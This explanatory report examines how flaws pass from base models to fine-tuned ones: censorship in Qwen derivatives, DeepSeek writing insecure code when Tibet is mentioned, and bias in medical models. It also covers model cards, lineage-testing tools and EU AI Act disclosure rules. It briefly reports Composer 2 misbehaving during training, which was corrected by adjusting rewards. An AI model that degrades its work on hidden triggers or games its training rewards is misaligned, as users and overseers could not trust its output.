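Developers can also train a flaw into a base model deliberately. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "socialist core values". A February 2024 standard requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that the authorities do not want answered. The rules cover services offered inside China, but the training that satisfies them can remain in open-weight models that people download elsewhere. A Japanese company that builds on Alibaba's Qwen models can therefore inherit behavior that complies with Chinese rules but is a defect in its own product.

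In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) identified 19 open models that six Japanese companies had made from Chinese base models. They tested four of these, all based on Qwen, along with 17 original Chinese models and four of Meta's Llama models.

The researchers asked each model 300 questions in Chinese and capped each answer at 100 tokens. The questions came from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had published to help developers comply with the rules. They were divided equally among three topics: overthrowing the government, harming national security or China's image, and splitting the country. The researchers searched the 7,500 answers for set phrases, counting "cannot answer" as a refusal and "as an AI language model" as a reservation.

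| Models | Number tested | Share of questions refused or answered with a reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 9 | 30 to 67 percent |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 34 and 66 percent |
| Aquila (Beijing Zhiyuan AI Research Institute) | 2 | 18 and 38 percent |
| Baichuan (Baichuan Intelligence) | 4 | 0 to 35 percent |
| Japanese derivatives of Qwen | 4 | 0, 0, 11 and 36 percent |
| Llama (Meta) | 4 | 0, 0.3, 1 and 21 percent |

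The average refusal rate was 41 percent for the Chinese models, 12 percent for the derivatives and 6 percent for Llama. The derivatives' average comes mostly from one of the four models, so these averages are weak evidence that the Chinese influence is gradually diluted. Two of the other derivatives never refused, and the third refused less often than Llama 2 13B, which has no Chinese ancestor.

Refusals are weak evidence of Chinese influence. One question asks how to use false information and inflammatory rhetoric to build support for Uyghur independence, and a cautious model from any country might refuse to answer it.

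The content of the answers is better evidence. The derivative that refused 11 percent of the questions described Taiwan as "an inseparable part of China". The one that refused 36 percent called the Uyghur independence movement "illegal, violent and destructive". Judging by the translations, neither answer contains any of the phrases the researchers searched for, so the percentages may leave out some of the clearest cases of inheritance. Ito and Takaguchi also checked answers by hand and confirmed that the other two derivatives had lost much of the slant.

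It is unclear why those two lost it. All four models had further pretraining on Japanese text, and developers rarely publish details of any fine-tuning after that. Ito and Takaguchi do not name the four derivatives or their exact base models, so readers can't compare each one with its own parent. A 36 percent rate of refusing or hedging would be far below Qwen 1.5 14B's 67 percent but slightly above Qwen 2.5 3B's 30 percent. The tests also don't show how the models would respond to a customer who asked the same questions in Japanese.

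The Chinese rules were public, so the Japanese companies could have expected the problem, but it is unknown whether they tested for it. The first of the 19 models came out in December 2023, and Ito and Takaguchi presented their first results in May 2025. Some of the models have been accepted into Japanese government-backed projects as "domestic base models", a label that hides their origin. The study reports no fixes and no harm to users. Because it doesn't name the models it tested, customers can't tell whether they are using one of them, and no company has been held accountable for the results.

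### DeepSeek's models and their descendants

Testers have paid a lot of attention to DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, but they have mostly tested its original models rather than models built on them. Both DeepSeek models in Ito and Takaguchi's study were originals.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated several DeepSeek models in September 2025 and found them much more likely than American models to carry out malicious instructions, and more likely to repeat Chinese government narratives. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when a programming request mentioned an unrelated subject that is politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike suspected that this was a side effect of political training rather than sabotage.

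Both organisations tested models that DeepSeek itself had released, not products that other companies had made from them, so the tests can't show whether the coding flaw survives fine-tuning. If it does, that would matter a great deal, because a firm that tested its coding assistant on ordinary requests would have no reason to mention Tibet and could miss the flaw.

Three of the 19 Japanese models derive from DeepSeek models, and people had downloaded them about 26,000 times by August 2025. They do not appear to be among the four that Ito and Takaguchi tested. At least two of them are built on models that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen on answers generated by R1. If one of these produced answers that favored Beijing's position on Taiwan, the slant could have come from Qwen, R1 or both.

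### Unequal errors in medical models

The medical evidence comes from stored data, not from treating patients. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) examined a model that Google had pretrained on chest X-rays for others to adapt. They built disease classifiers from it and compared these with a conventional network trained for the same purpose.

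The classifiers built on Google's model showed larger differences between patient groups than the conventional network, which learned from the same X-rays. For instance, they were worse at recognising healthy X-rays of women and at detecting fluid around the lungs in Black patients. The comparison points to the base model as a source of the problem, and the researchers concluded that the model might be unsafe for clinical use. They did not establish which of its training images were responsible or study a hospital that used it, so they identified no injured patient who might be owed compensation.

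Chen and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, was about 18 percent less accurate on medical questions in languages other than English, which resembles the dialect problem in the patient-message case. But this was a test of the base model, and a clinical product made from it could do better or worse.

### Rarity or poor tracing?

Except for the abuse images, testers found all of these flaws before anyone had linked them to a particular injury. Users notice faults but can seldom tell where they began. Chen and colleagues cite an MIT student who asked an image tool to make her portrait look more professional. The tool gave her lighter skin and blue eyes. They count this as an inherited flaw, and it may well be one, but it could also have come from fine-tuning or from instructions the tool's maker added.

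Incident databases have the same limitation because they depend heavily on press reports. The AI Incident Database has an entry on Stable Diffusion's training data because Thiel had already traced the problem. A hospital queue that ranks some patients slightly too low would probably never make the news, and if it did, the report would likely name the hospital or the software firm rather than the base model.

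Openness also affects which flaws are found. Thiel could search LAION-5B because anyone could download it. A private dataset could contain far more abuse images, and he would have had no way to search it. LAION makes a similar argument for publishing datasets, which is fair but does not excuse the weak filtering before release. Unfortunately, a developer that publishes its data may therefore look worse than a competitor that has the same flaws but publishes nothing.

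A very large number of models have never been checked. Ito and Takaguchi's study covers four derivatives, but they counted 5,125 fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's models on Hugging Face in August 2025. They also point out that some companies build Qwen or DeepSeek into internal systems, which do not appear in public lists.

Some inherited flaws disappear. Two of those four derivatives had lost most of the political slant, and in laboratory experiments fine-tuning often overwrites a bias when the new data contradict it. But even if the four had been a random sample, which they were not, the true rate of inheritance could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 93 percent.

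The small number of traced cases is therefore poor evidence that inherited flaws are rare. The number is probably small mainly because tracing is poor. Even the best documented case was discovered only because the dataset was public and one researcher followed up a tip about a single caption.

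## What can a fine-tuner learn from model cards and lineage tests?

A company choosing a base model can rarely examine the training data, so it relies on its own tests and on what the developer publishes. This is usually a model card, a short document about the model's uses, tests and limits. If a supplier does not name the base model behind its product, a lineage test may identify it by comparing the product with models of known origin. Neither a model card nor a lineage test will reveal a flaw that nobody has tested for.

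### The sections of a model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format as a one- to two-page record, with nine sections, that accompanies a released model. In the patient-message case, a careful base-model developer could use some of these sections to warn the software firm about the dialect problem.

| Section | What it should contain | Could it reveal the dialect flaw? |
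|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, training method, licence, contact | No, but the version helps to match a known fault to the right release |
| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses the developer advises against | Only as a hint, for example if the developer advises against medical use |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and conditions that may affect performance, and which of them the developer tested | Yes, if the card lists dialect as relevant but untested |
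| Metrics | Measures of performance, decision thresholds, uncertainty | Not by itself |
| Evaluation data | The test datasets and the reasons for choosing them | Indirectly, if the datasets plainly contain no dialect |
| Training data | Ideally as much detail as for the test data, and at least the mix of groups | Indirectly, if the dialect's share is tiny |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Yes, if the developer tested the dialect separately |
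| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, attempts to reduce them | Perhaps |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, including groups missing from the tests | Yes, if the developer admits the gap |

The quantitative analyses in a model card matter most, because they break the overall score down by group. The factors section is also valuable, because developers are asked to explain any difference between the factors they consider relevant and those they tested. An honest developer therefore has to disclose any relevant factors that weren't tested.

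The suggested model card entries don't include the earlier model that the new one came from. One of Mitchell and colleagues' two example cards describes a smile detector that researchers had pretrained to recognise faces and then fine-tuned, but it doesn't name the face-recognition model or the data behind it. When the detector reported a smile, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. A reader of the card can't tell whether the fault came from pretraining or fine-tuning. Mitchell and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on more pictures of older men, which could work in either case, judging by Wang and Russakovsky's experiments.

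The other example is a classifier for toxic comments. Its first version performed badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better. The card for version 5 would falsely reassure a company that had built its product on the first version.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card is only as reliable as the person who writes it. They recommend outside audits as well.

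### How complete real cards are

The largest audit, now mainly of historical interest, is *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024). It examined all 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. The 32,111 models with cards, about 43 percent of the total, accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads. The audit then searched those cards for keywords that marked each standard section.

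| Section | Share of all cards that had it | Share among the top 100 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Over time, developers were filling in the training section more often and the limitations and evaluation sections less often.

A fine-tuner could learn less about flaws than these rates suggest, since a vague section counted as much as a thorough one. The audit gives no separate rate for bias. The closest figure is that 30.1 percent of the limitations sections, or about 5 percent of all cards, discussed limitations of the training data, such as bias or narrow coverage. The evaluation sections tended to give one score for a whole test set, which would not show the dialect flaw.

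At least one developer did warn in its model card that, because the model came from BERT, "it may have the same biases embedded within the original BERT model". This is honest and better than silence, but a fine-tuner can't learn from it which biases to test for, because the same warning would be true of almost any model built on BERT.

A detailed model card may not involve any new testing. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, one of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and downloads rose moderately afterwards. The cards averaged nearly 600 words, but each took only about 40 minutes to write. That is hardly enough time to test a model for unequal errors, so the cards probably contained only what people already knew.

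A more recent audit, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), found evaluation metrics in more than 90 percent of 100 Hugging Face cards. About 60 percent listed uses for which the model was unsuitable, and only about 20 percent covered interpretability (how the model reaches its output). Documentation may have improved since 2022, but the difference may also come from sampling. Liang and colleagues included every card on the site, many presumably by hobbyists, and a sample of 100 could easily contain a larger share of serious releases.

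The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates companies on everything they disclose about their main model, whether or not it is in the card. Its researchers check 100 items for each company and award one point for each adequate disclosure. In the latest edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies:

- 12 published tests of what the model can do.
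- 7 disclosed which other models it derives from.
- 4 tested its risks before release and published the results at release (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI).
- 1, IBM, published enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests.
- None disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data.

Overlap between training data and test data can make a weak model look strong. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) mentions that OpenAI stopped reporting results on a popular coding test after finding that leading models could produce the reference answers from memory. If a model card doesn't mention overlap, a fine-tuner can't tell whether a good score reflects ability or memory.

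The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but this probably exaggerates the decline. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 items, kept only 9 unchanged and made several stricter.

Alibaba's result is more relevant to fine-tuners, because thousands of fine-tuned models descend from its Qwen family. Alibaba earned 75 percent of the points for basic information about the model but none for risks or for measures to reduce them. DeepSeek also earned 75 percent for basic information, and 20 percent in each of the other two categories. A company could therefore learn a good deal about how these models work but very little about their flaws. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, gives Alibaba an overall score of 26 and DeepSeek 32, although both release their weights. Both companies have since released newer models, to which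 these scores may not apply.

Wan and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why developers report ability tests more often than risk tests. Good ability results help to sell a model, whereas published risks could help someone sue its developer. Copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from describing their training data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of the most advanced models still rarely published results on responsible-AI benchmarks. The EU AI Act now requires some documentation, but much of it remains voluntary elsewhere.

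### What Cursor disclosed about Composer 2

VentureBeat reported that Anysphere's announcement of Composer 2 in March 2026 called the model "frontier-level coding intelligence" but didn't mention that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

Within hours of Composer 2's release, a developer discovered without a lineage test that Cursor had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi. The developer routed Cursor's traffic through a local proxy and found Kimi's identifier in an outgoing request. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), however, credits Moonshot's own employees with the discovery. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor confirmed the model's origin after users pressed for an explanation.

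In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used the model through a hosting company, Fireworks, under an authorised commercial partnership. A user on Cursor's forum, in the thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, quoted a clause from the model's licence that requires a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the Kimi name prominently. The partnership may have had different terms, so it is unclear whether Cursor broke the licence.

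Cursor has been open about the base model since then. *A technical report on Composer 2*, by Rush, named the model on the company's website, and Cursor named it again when releasing the next version, Composer 2.5.

The base model's share of the total computing is a poor guide to inherited flaws, because whether a flaw survives depends largely on whether the new training data contradict it. A Cursor employee defended Composer 2 by saying that only about a quarter of the computing behind it came from its base model, Kimi. That may be a fair answer to the charge that Cursor had merely renamed someone else's work. But Cursor's extra training was mostly on code, so it could easily have changed how the model wrote code while leaving its answers about Chinese politics much as they were.

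Cursor's technical report is far more detailed than a typical model card and gives the base model's name and size. To choose among candidates, Cursor considered how efficiently each ran and tested its programming knowledge, its ability to predict the company's own code, and its ability to keep track of state, such as the changing values in a program. These tests are sensible for a coding product, but none would detect political slant, memorised private data or a backdoor.

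Cursor watched for bad behaviour during its own training. When the model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, for example, the company adjusted the rewards. That fault was easy to notice because it appeared in ordinary work. A flaw like the one CrowdStrike linked to mentions of Tibet would be much harder to notice, because Cursor's main benchmark comes from its engineers' own coding sessions. This isn't evidence that Kimi has such a flaw, but these tests would probably miss it if it did.

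### How lineage tests work

A lineage test needs a definition of descent. Cisco, a networking and security company, has published one along with an open-source tool, the Model Provenance Kit. Under this definition, a model descends from another if a chain of steps connects their weights. A step can be further training, a mechanical change such as compression or merging, or distillation, which trains a new model to imitate an older one. Sharing an architecture, training data or a tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) is not enough.

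The comparison has up to three stages, starting with the cheapest.

**Architecture.** The tester compares the published dimensions of the two models, such as the number and width of their layers, and then their tokenizers. Cisco's tool can match architectures in milliseconds, but a match is weak evidence of shared lineage because developers often copy successful designs. Open LLaMA has the same architecture and tokenizer as Meta's Llama 2, yet its developers trained it from scratch.

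Fine-tuning often changes the base model's weights only slightly, whereas two models trained separately end up with very different weights even if they have the same design.

As a simplified illustration, take a million weights from each model and treat them as two long lists. Their cosine similarity is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. If fine-tuning adds a change at right angles to the original list and 5 percent as long, the similarity is

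1 / √(1 + 0.05²) ≈ 0.999.

For two unrelated lists of random numbers centred on zero, it is typically about 1/√1,000,000, or 0.001. No fine-tuner would produce the far higher figure by accident.

Real comparisons are harder because someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder the units in its network, which moves the weights around without changing the output. Cisco also warns that sellers may rewrite a model's metadata, replace its tokenizer or make several changes in succession. Cisco's tool combines five measurements of the weights into one score. Cisco reports that it was 96.4 percent accurate on 111 pairs of models, with four misses. With so few pairs, its true accuracy on similar models could be anywhere from about 91 to 99 percent, and it could be lower on disguised models.

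If a model is available only as a hosted service, a tester can't see its weights but can compare its answers with another model's. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives pairs of models the same prompts and counts how often both produce the same next token. If two models agree significantly more often than unrelated models do, one is judged to come from the other. In a trial with more than 600 models, 90 to 95 percent of the links the test reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the real links. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, which is small today.

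Cisco's definition works well for licence disputes but less well for finding inherited flaws. Cisco treats models as unrelated when the evidence is ambiguous, because a false accusation can do immediate damage. A hospital checking whether a dangerous flaw affects its product would probably prefer a false alarm to a missed connection.

The definition also leaves out flaws that models get from shared training data. Two image generators trained separately on LAION-5B would count as unrelated, even if both had learned from the same photographs of abuse. The 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 would also count as unrelated, although a flaw in one is a good reason to check the other.

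### Nvidia's Nemotron and Alibaba's Qwen

*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) examines whether signs of a base model remain after another company has trained it further and renamed it. The researchers work for Cisco and VAIL, which has its own fingerprinting method. Both companies have an interest in showing that such tests are useful.

Researchers tried two lineage tests on Nvidia's Nemotron models because Nvidia documents their origins. Some of the models started from Alibaba's Qwen weights, some from Meta's Llama, and others from weights Nvidia had trained itself. Cisco's tool compared the models' weights. VAIL ran each model on fixed input tokens, approximated its response with a linear function, and recorded the sizes of that function's eigenvalues, which measure how strongly it stretches certain inputs.

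For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the most similar models in a large catalogue and counted how many were Qwen models. Cisco used the 15 nearest of 184 models, and VAIL the 100 nearest of 1,159.

| Origin of the Nemotron models' weights | Qwen's average share of neighbours, Cisco (range) | Qwen's average share of neighbours, VAIL (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (7–33%) | 28.1% (0–54%) |
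| Nvidia | 11.9% (7–33%) | 20.4% (1–38%) |
| Llama | 0% (0–0%) | 3.9% (0–18%) |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Qwen models were 1.74 times as common among the neighbours of Qwen-based Nemotron models as in Cisco's catalogue overall. For VAIL's catalogue, the ratio was 1.89. Both methods ranked the three groups in the order that Nvidia's documents would suggest. If the origins were unrelated to the scores, only about one or two in 100,000 random reshufflings would produce an ordering this strong. Google's and Meta's models, which have no documented Qwen ancestry, did not have unusually many Qwen neighbours.

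This is good evidence that further training leaves detectable traces, on average, but much weaker evidence that the method can identify the origin of one unknown model. Under Cisco's test, the Qwen-based models and those with Nvidia's own weights both ranged from 7 to 33 percent. Under VAIL's test, at least one Qwen-based model had no Qwen neighbours. A buyer who found that a quarter of a model's neighbours were Qwen models could not safely conclude much about its origin. Comparing the model directly with its suspected parent would probably work better, because the neighbour count includes many Qwen models that are not the parent.

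A match can also have several explanations. Nvidia used Qwen models to generate some of its training data, which could make a Nemotron model behave like Qwen without containing any of its weights. This might explain why VAIL, but not Cisco, found more Qwen neighbours than expected for models with Nvidia's own weights. But the two catalogues also differ, and Chang and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

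Even proof that one model descends from another would not show that a particular flaw had survived. The two Japanese models derived from Qwen, for example, lost most of its political slant. Descent also does not show who controls a model now.

### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists a product's components. Software companies use these lists to check whether a newly discovered vulnerability affects their products. An AI bill of materials does the same for models and data. Chang and colleagues suggest it could record the base model, how the developer changed it, the main datasets, any models that generated training data or scored answers, the licences, and anyone who can still update the product.

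Such a list would have settled the question about Composer 2 on the first day. It would also help with longer chains. Nvidia's AceReason-Nemotron-7B came from a DeepSeek model that had come from Qwen, so a flaw in it could have come from any of at least three companies. When each company lists only the model it started from, a buyer can trace the whole chain only if every earlier company kept a list too.

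Recording the base model need not take much work, because the training software already has to load its weights. There is a precedent on Hugging Face, where model-building tools seem to have automatically added the environmental impact section to 542 of the 639 cards that had one in Liang and colleagues' audit. Datasets and the models used to create them are harder to record, particularly if the developer wants to keep them secret.

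But fine-tuners can't learn a base model's flaws from its name. Suppose the software firm gives the hospital a complete bill of materials, with the exact version of the 8-billion-parameter base model. The hospital finds the developer's card, which has good scores on standard tests but nothing about the dialect, so the hospital still doesn't know that some patients will wait too long.

The list becomes more useful once somebody finds the flaw. Cisco points out that if an upstream model turns out to have a backdoor or a systematic bias, companies will need to know which of their models to review. An inventory that records only each product's seller could miss some of them. Companies would still have to test each product, because fine-tuning may have removed the flaw from some. They would also need someone to tell them that the flaw had been found.

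The software firm does not have to wait for this. It could collect 200 messages in the dialect, ask experienced nurses to rank them, and compare the model's rankings with theirs. If the true accuracy were 70 percent, the accuracy measured on 200 messages would usually fall between about 64 and 76 percent, far below the 95 percent the model achieves for everyone else.

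## What must the base-model developer disclose under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act requires many base-model developers to give information to the companies that build on their models, but it does not clearly require them to disclose known flaws. Developers of free and open-source models must disclose even less to these companies, unless the model is in the most capable class.

These rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and fit into many systems. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A provider can be based outside the EU.

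As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token. The base model in the patient-message case has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. That is enough for the rules to apply if its developer offers the model in the EU.

### The four duties in Article 53

The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online copy of the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists four duties:

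- (a) Write technical documentation and keep it up to date. It covers how the developer trained and tested the model and "the results of its evaluation". It goes to authorities, on request.
- (b) Give information to companies that intend to build the model into AI systems. This must enable them to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to meet their own duties under the Act.
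- (c) Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- (d) Publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training.

The authorities in (a) are national regulators and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

Only the training summary is open to everyone, including the hospital. A recital to the Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, calls for a summary that is broad in scope rather than technically detailed. If a summary named a dataset like LAION-5B, fine-tuners would know they might be affected once somebody found abuse images in it. But a list of sources would not show how few of the 15 trillion tokens were in the patients' dialect.

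The software firm therefore depends mainly on duty (b).

### What authorities get and what companies get

Annex XI lists the minimum content of the documentation for authorities, and Annex XII lists the minimum information for companies that build on the model. The table compares the two lists, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu (*Annex XI*) and the European Commission (*Annex XII*).

| Information | Annex XI: authorities | Annex XII: companies building on the model |
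|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, use policy, release date, licence | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats | Yes | Yes |
| How to integrate the model into a system | Yes | Yes, with more detail on software and hardware |
| Type and origin of the data, and how the developer curated them | Yes | Yes |
| Amount and main characteristics of the data | Yes | No |
| Methods for detecting unsuitable sources and identifiable biases | Yes, where applicable | No |
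| Design choices and the reasons for them | Yes | No |
| Computing power and energy used | Yes | No |
| Evaluation results and methods for identifying limitations | Only for models with systemic risk | No |
| Adversarial testing | Only for models with systemic risk, where applicable | No |
| Known defects | Not listed | Not listed |

The Act is slightly inconsistent about which providers must document evaluation results. Article 53 requires every provider to include them in its technical documentation, but Annex XI lists them only for the most capable models. Under either reading, the results go to authorities, not to the software firm.

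A developer could therefore supply every item in Annex XII without mentioning a test in which its model misread the dialect. The firm would learn the model's size, its licence and roughly where the data came from. Any duty to disclose the failed test would have to come from the Act's general wording on capabilities and limitations.

### The Code of Practice's form

Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to demonstrate that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign must show the Commission that they comply in some other way. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which has boxes beside each item to show who should receive it. Signatories must offer companies the items marked for them without waiting for a request, but authorities have to request theirs.

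| Item in the form | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier general-purpose models from which the developer made this one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended or restricted uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Broad types of data source, such as web crawling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer cleaned and processed the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Subjects, regions and languages that the data cover | Yes | Yes | No |
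| How the developer obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Methods for detecting unsuitable sources, including child abuse material | Yes | Yes | No |
| Methods for addressing biases in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Test results | No entry | No entry | No entry |
| Known defects | No entry | No entry | No entry |

The first item improves on many model cards because it records the model's lineage. A company that buys a fine-tuned model should learn which general-purpose model it came from, if the seller is required to fill in the form.

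The entry on languages would probably help the software firm most, but the developer does not have to share it. Even if the developer did, a particular dialect might well go unmentioned, because the recommended length is 200 words for the training, testing and validation data together.

National authorities can obtain these items through the AI Office when they need them to assess a high-risk system (one in a closely regulated use, such as a medical device) built on someone else's model. An authority inspecting a product could therefore read about the developer's bias checks even if the product's maker had never seen that information.

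The form is also a poor way to report flaws that emerge later. Signatories promise to update their documentation when the information in it changes, but the form has no entry for defects. A developer that discovered the dialect problem a year after release could therefore truthfully leave every answer unchanged.

### How much can "a good understanding" require?

There is a fairly strong case for reading the phrase "good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" broadly. The Act itself mentions limitations, and Annex XII sets only a minimum. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models also tie this understanding to what companies need to integrate a model into a product and meet their own obligations. A firm whose product decides which patients a nurse sees first needs to know which patients the model gets wrong.

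The Code requires signatories to supply extra information, normally within 14 days, when a company asks for it and needs it to understand the limitations relevant to its product. If the software firm asked whether the developer had tested this dialect, and the developer had bad results on file, it would struggle to justify withholding them entirely.

Both the Act and the Code protect trade secrets and confidential business information. A developer could plausibly refuse on these grounds to reveal the exact mix of its training data, since competitors might copy it. A warning that the model underrates symptoms described in one dialect gives away much less. The developer might lose some customers by issuing it, but that alone does not seem a good reason to treat the warning as a secret. The developer could still insist that its detailed results were confidential, and the firm would find this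 difficult to dispute without seeing them.

A developer's ignorance of a flaw is probably a bigger obstacle to disclosure than secrecy. Article 53 does not expressly require a developer to test for any particular weakness, so one that never tested its model on a given dialect could honestly say it knew of no problem. Article 55 expressly requires evaluation of models with systemic risk, which suggests that lawmakers did not mean to require it of every provider. One could still argue that a developer cannot give a good understanding of a model's limitations without looking for them.

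The right to extra information is also of limited use if the firm doesn't suspect a problem. The firm could partly address this by asking for all known weaknesses, all results broken down by group of speakers, and a list of groups the developer hasn't tested. The hospital can't make such a request under these provisions because it uses an AI system rather than providing one.

On the most reasonable reading, the clause requires a developer to disclose a serious flaw that it knows about and that bears on a use it supports. The clause is much less likely to require the developer to discover the flaw. The Commission's guidelines don't settle the matter, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

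### The exemption for free and open-source models

Duties (a) and (b) do not apply to a model that meets all these conditions:

- Its licence is free and open-source, and allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it.
- Its parameters are public, along with information about its architecture and use.
- It is not a model with systemic risk.

The Commission's FAQ adds that the developer must not monetise the model. Publishing the weights is therefore not enough on its own. For example, a developer that banned others from modifying them would not qualify.

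If the developer in the patient-message case meets these conditions, it owes the software firm no documentation under Article 53, even if it already knows about the dialect flaw. The Code's 14-day rule doesn't apply either. The developer must still have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content, and cooperate with authorities. If it instead sold access to the same model as a hosted service, it would have to provide the Annex XII information and, as a signatory of the Code, answer the firm's questions.

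The Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open-source models contribute to research and innovation, and that openness already provides transparency. This has some merit, since the software firm can run as many tests as it likes on weights it has downloaded, and the developer may not know who its fine-tuners are. But the firm can't learn from the weights what the developer found in its own tests, and open releases rarely include a full record of the training data. Even a developer that couldn't contact each fine-tuner could publish a one-page list of known flaws.

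The exemption matters a great deal for inherited flaws because open-weight models are the easiest to fine-tune.

Developers lose the open-source exemption once their model counts as having systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The patient-message model used about one-fourteenth of that amount. With the same number of parameters, it would need more than 200 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold.

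### Do the extra duties for the most capable models cover dialect bias?

A developer whose model reaches the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, though it can argue that the model should not be in this class. If the classification stands, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives four additional duties:

- Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
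- Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level.
- Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures.
- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

Whether these duties cover an ordinary flaw depends on the definition of systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and able to spread at scale along the supply chain. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to, for example, public health or fundamental rights.

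A dialect flaw in a popular base model could plausibly spread to hundreds of hospitals and harm both health and equal treatment. But it fits the first part of the definition badly, because small and old models misread dialects too, and the flaw comes from lacking an ability rather than from having an advanced one. In a statement reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, drafters of the Code's safety chapter called the link to the most advanced capabilities the core of the definition. They expected the duties to cover only about 5 to 15 providers.

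Civil-society groups have objected to this narrow reading. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that one of the Act's recitals expressly mentions harmful bias and discrimination, but the draft put them on a list of optional risks. The final Code's appendix does list discriminatory bias and unreliable performance among the sources of systemic risk, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes threats to fundamental rights among the large-scale harms that these providers must address, alongside risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

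A developer in this class should therefore consider discrimination when it looks for systemic risks, but it does not have to test each dialect. An ordinary dialect flaw probably remains outside Article 55 unless its effects are both grave and widespread. If a broad evaluation revealed the flaw, the developer would have to record the result for authorities, while the software firm would again depend on the "good understanding" clause.

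Incident reports have a similar limit. If the model contributed to a patient's death, its developer might have to report the death, but only after hearing of it from someone further down the chain. The report would go to the AI Office, and Article 55 does not require the developer to warn other fine-tuners.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for a developer with a turnover below €500 million and €300 million for one with a turnover of €10 billion.

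Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If the patient-message model came out in 2024, the software firm would have to wait until August 2027 for any documentation it is owed.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, thinks the office now expects providers to have drafted the necessary documentation.

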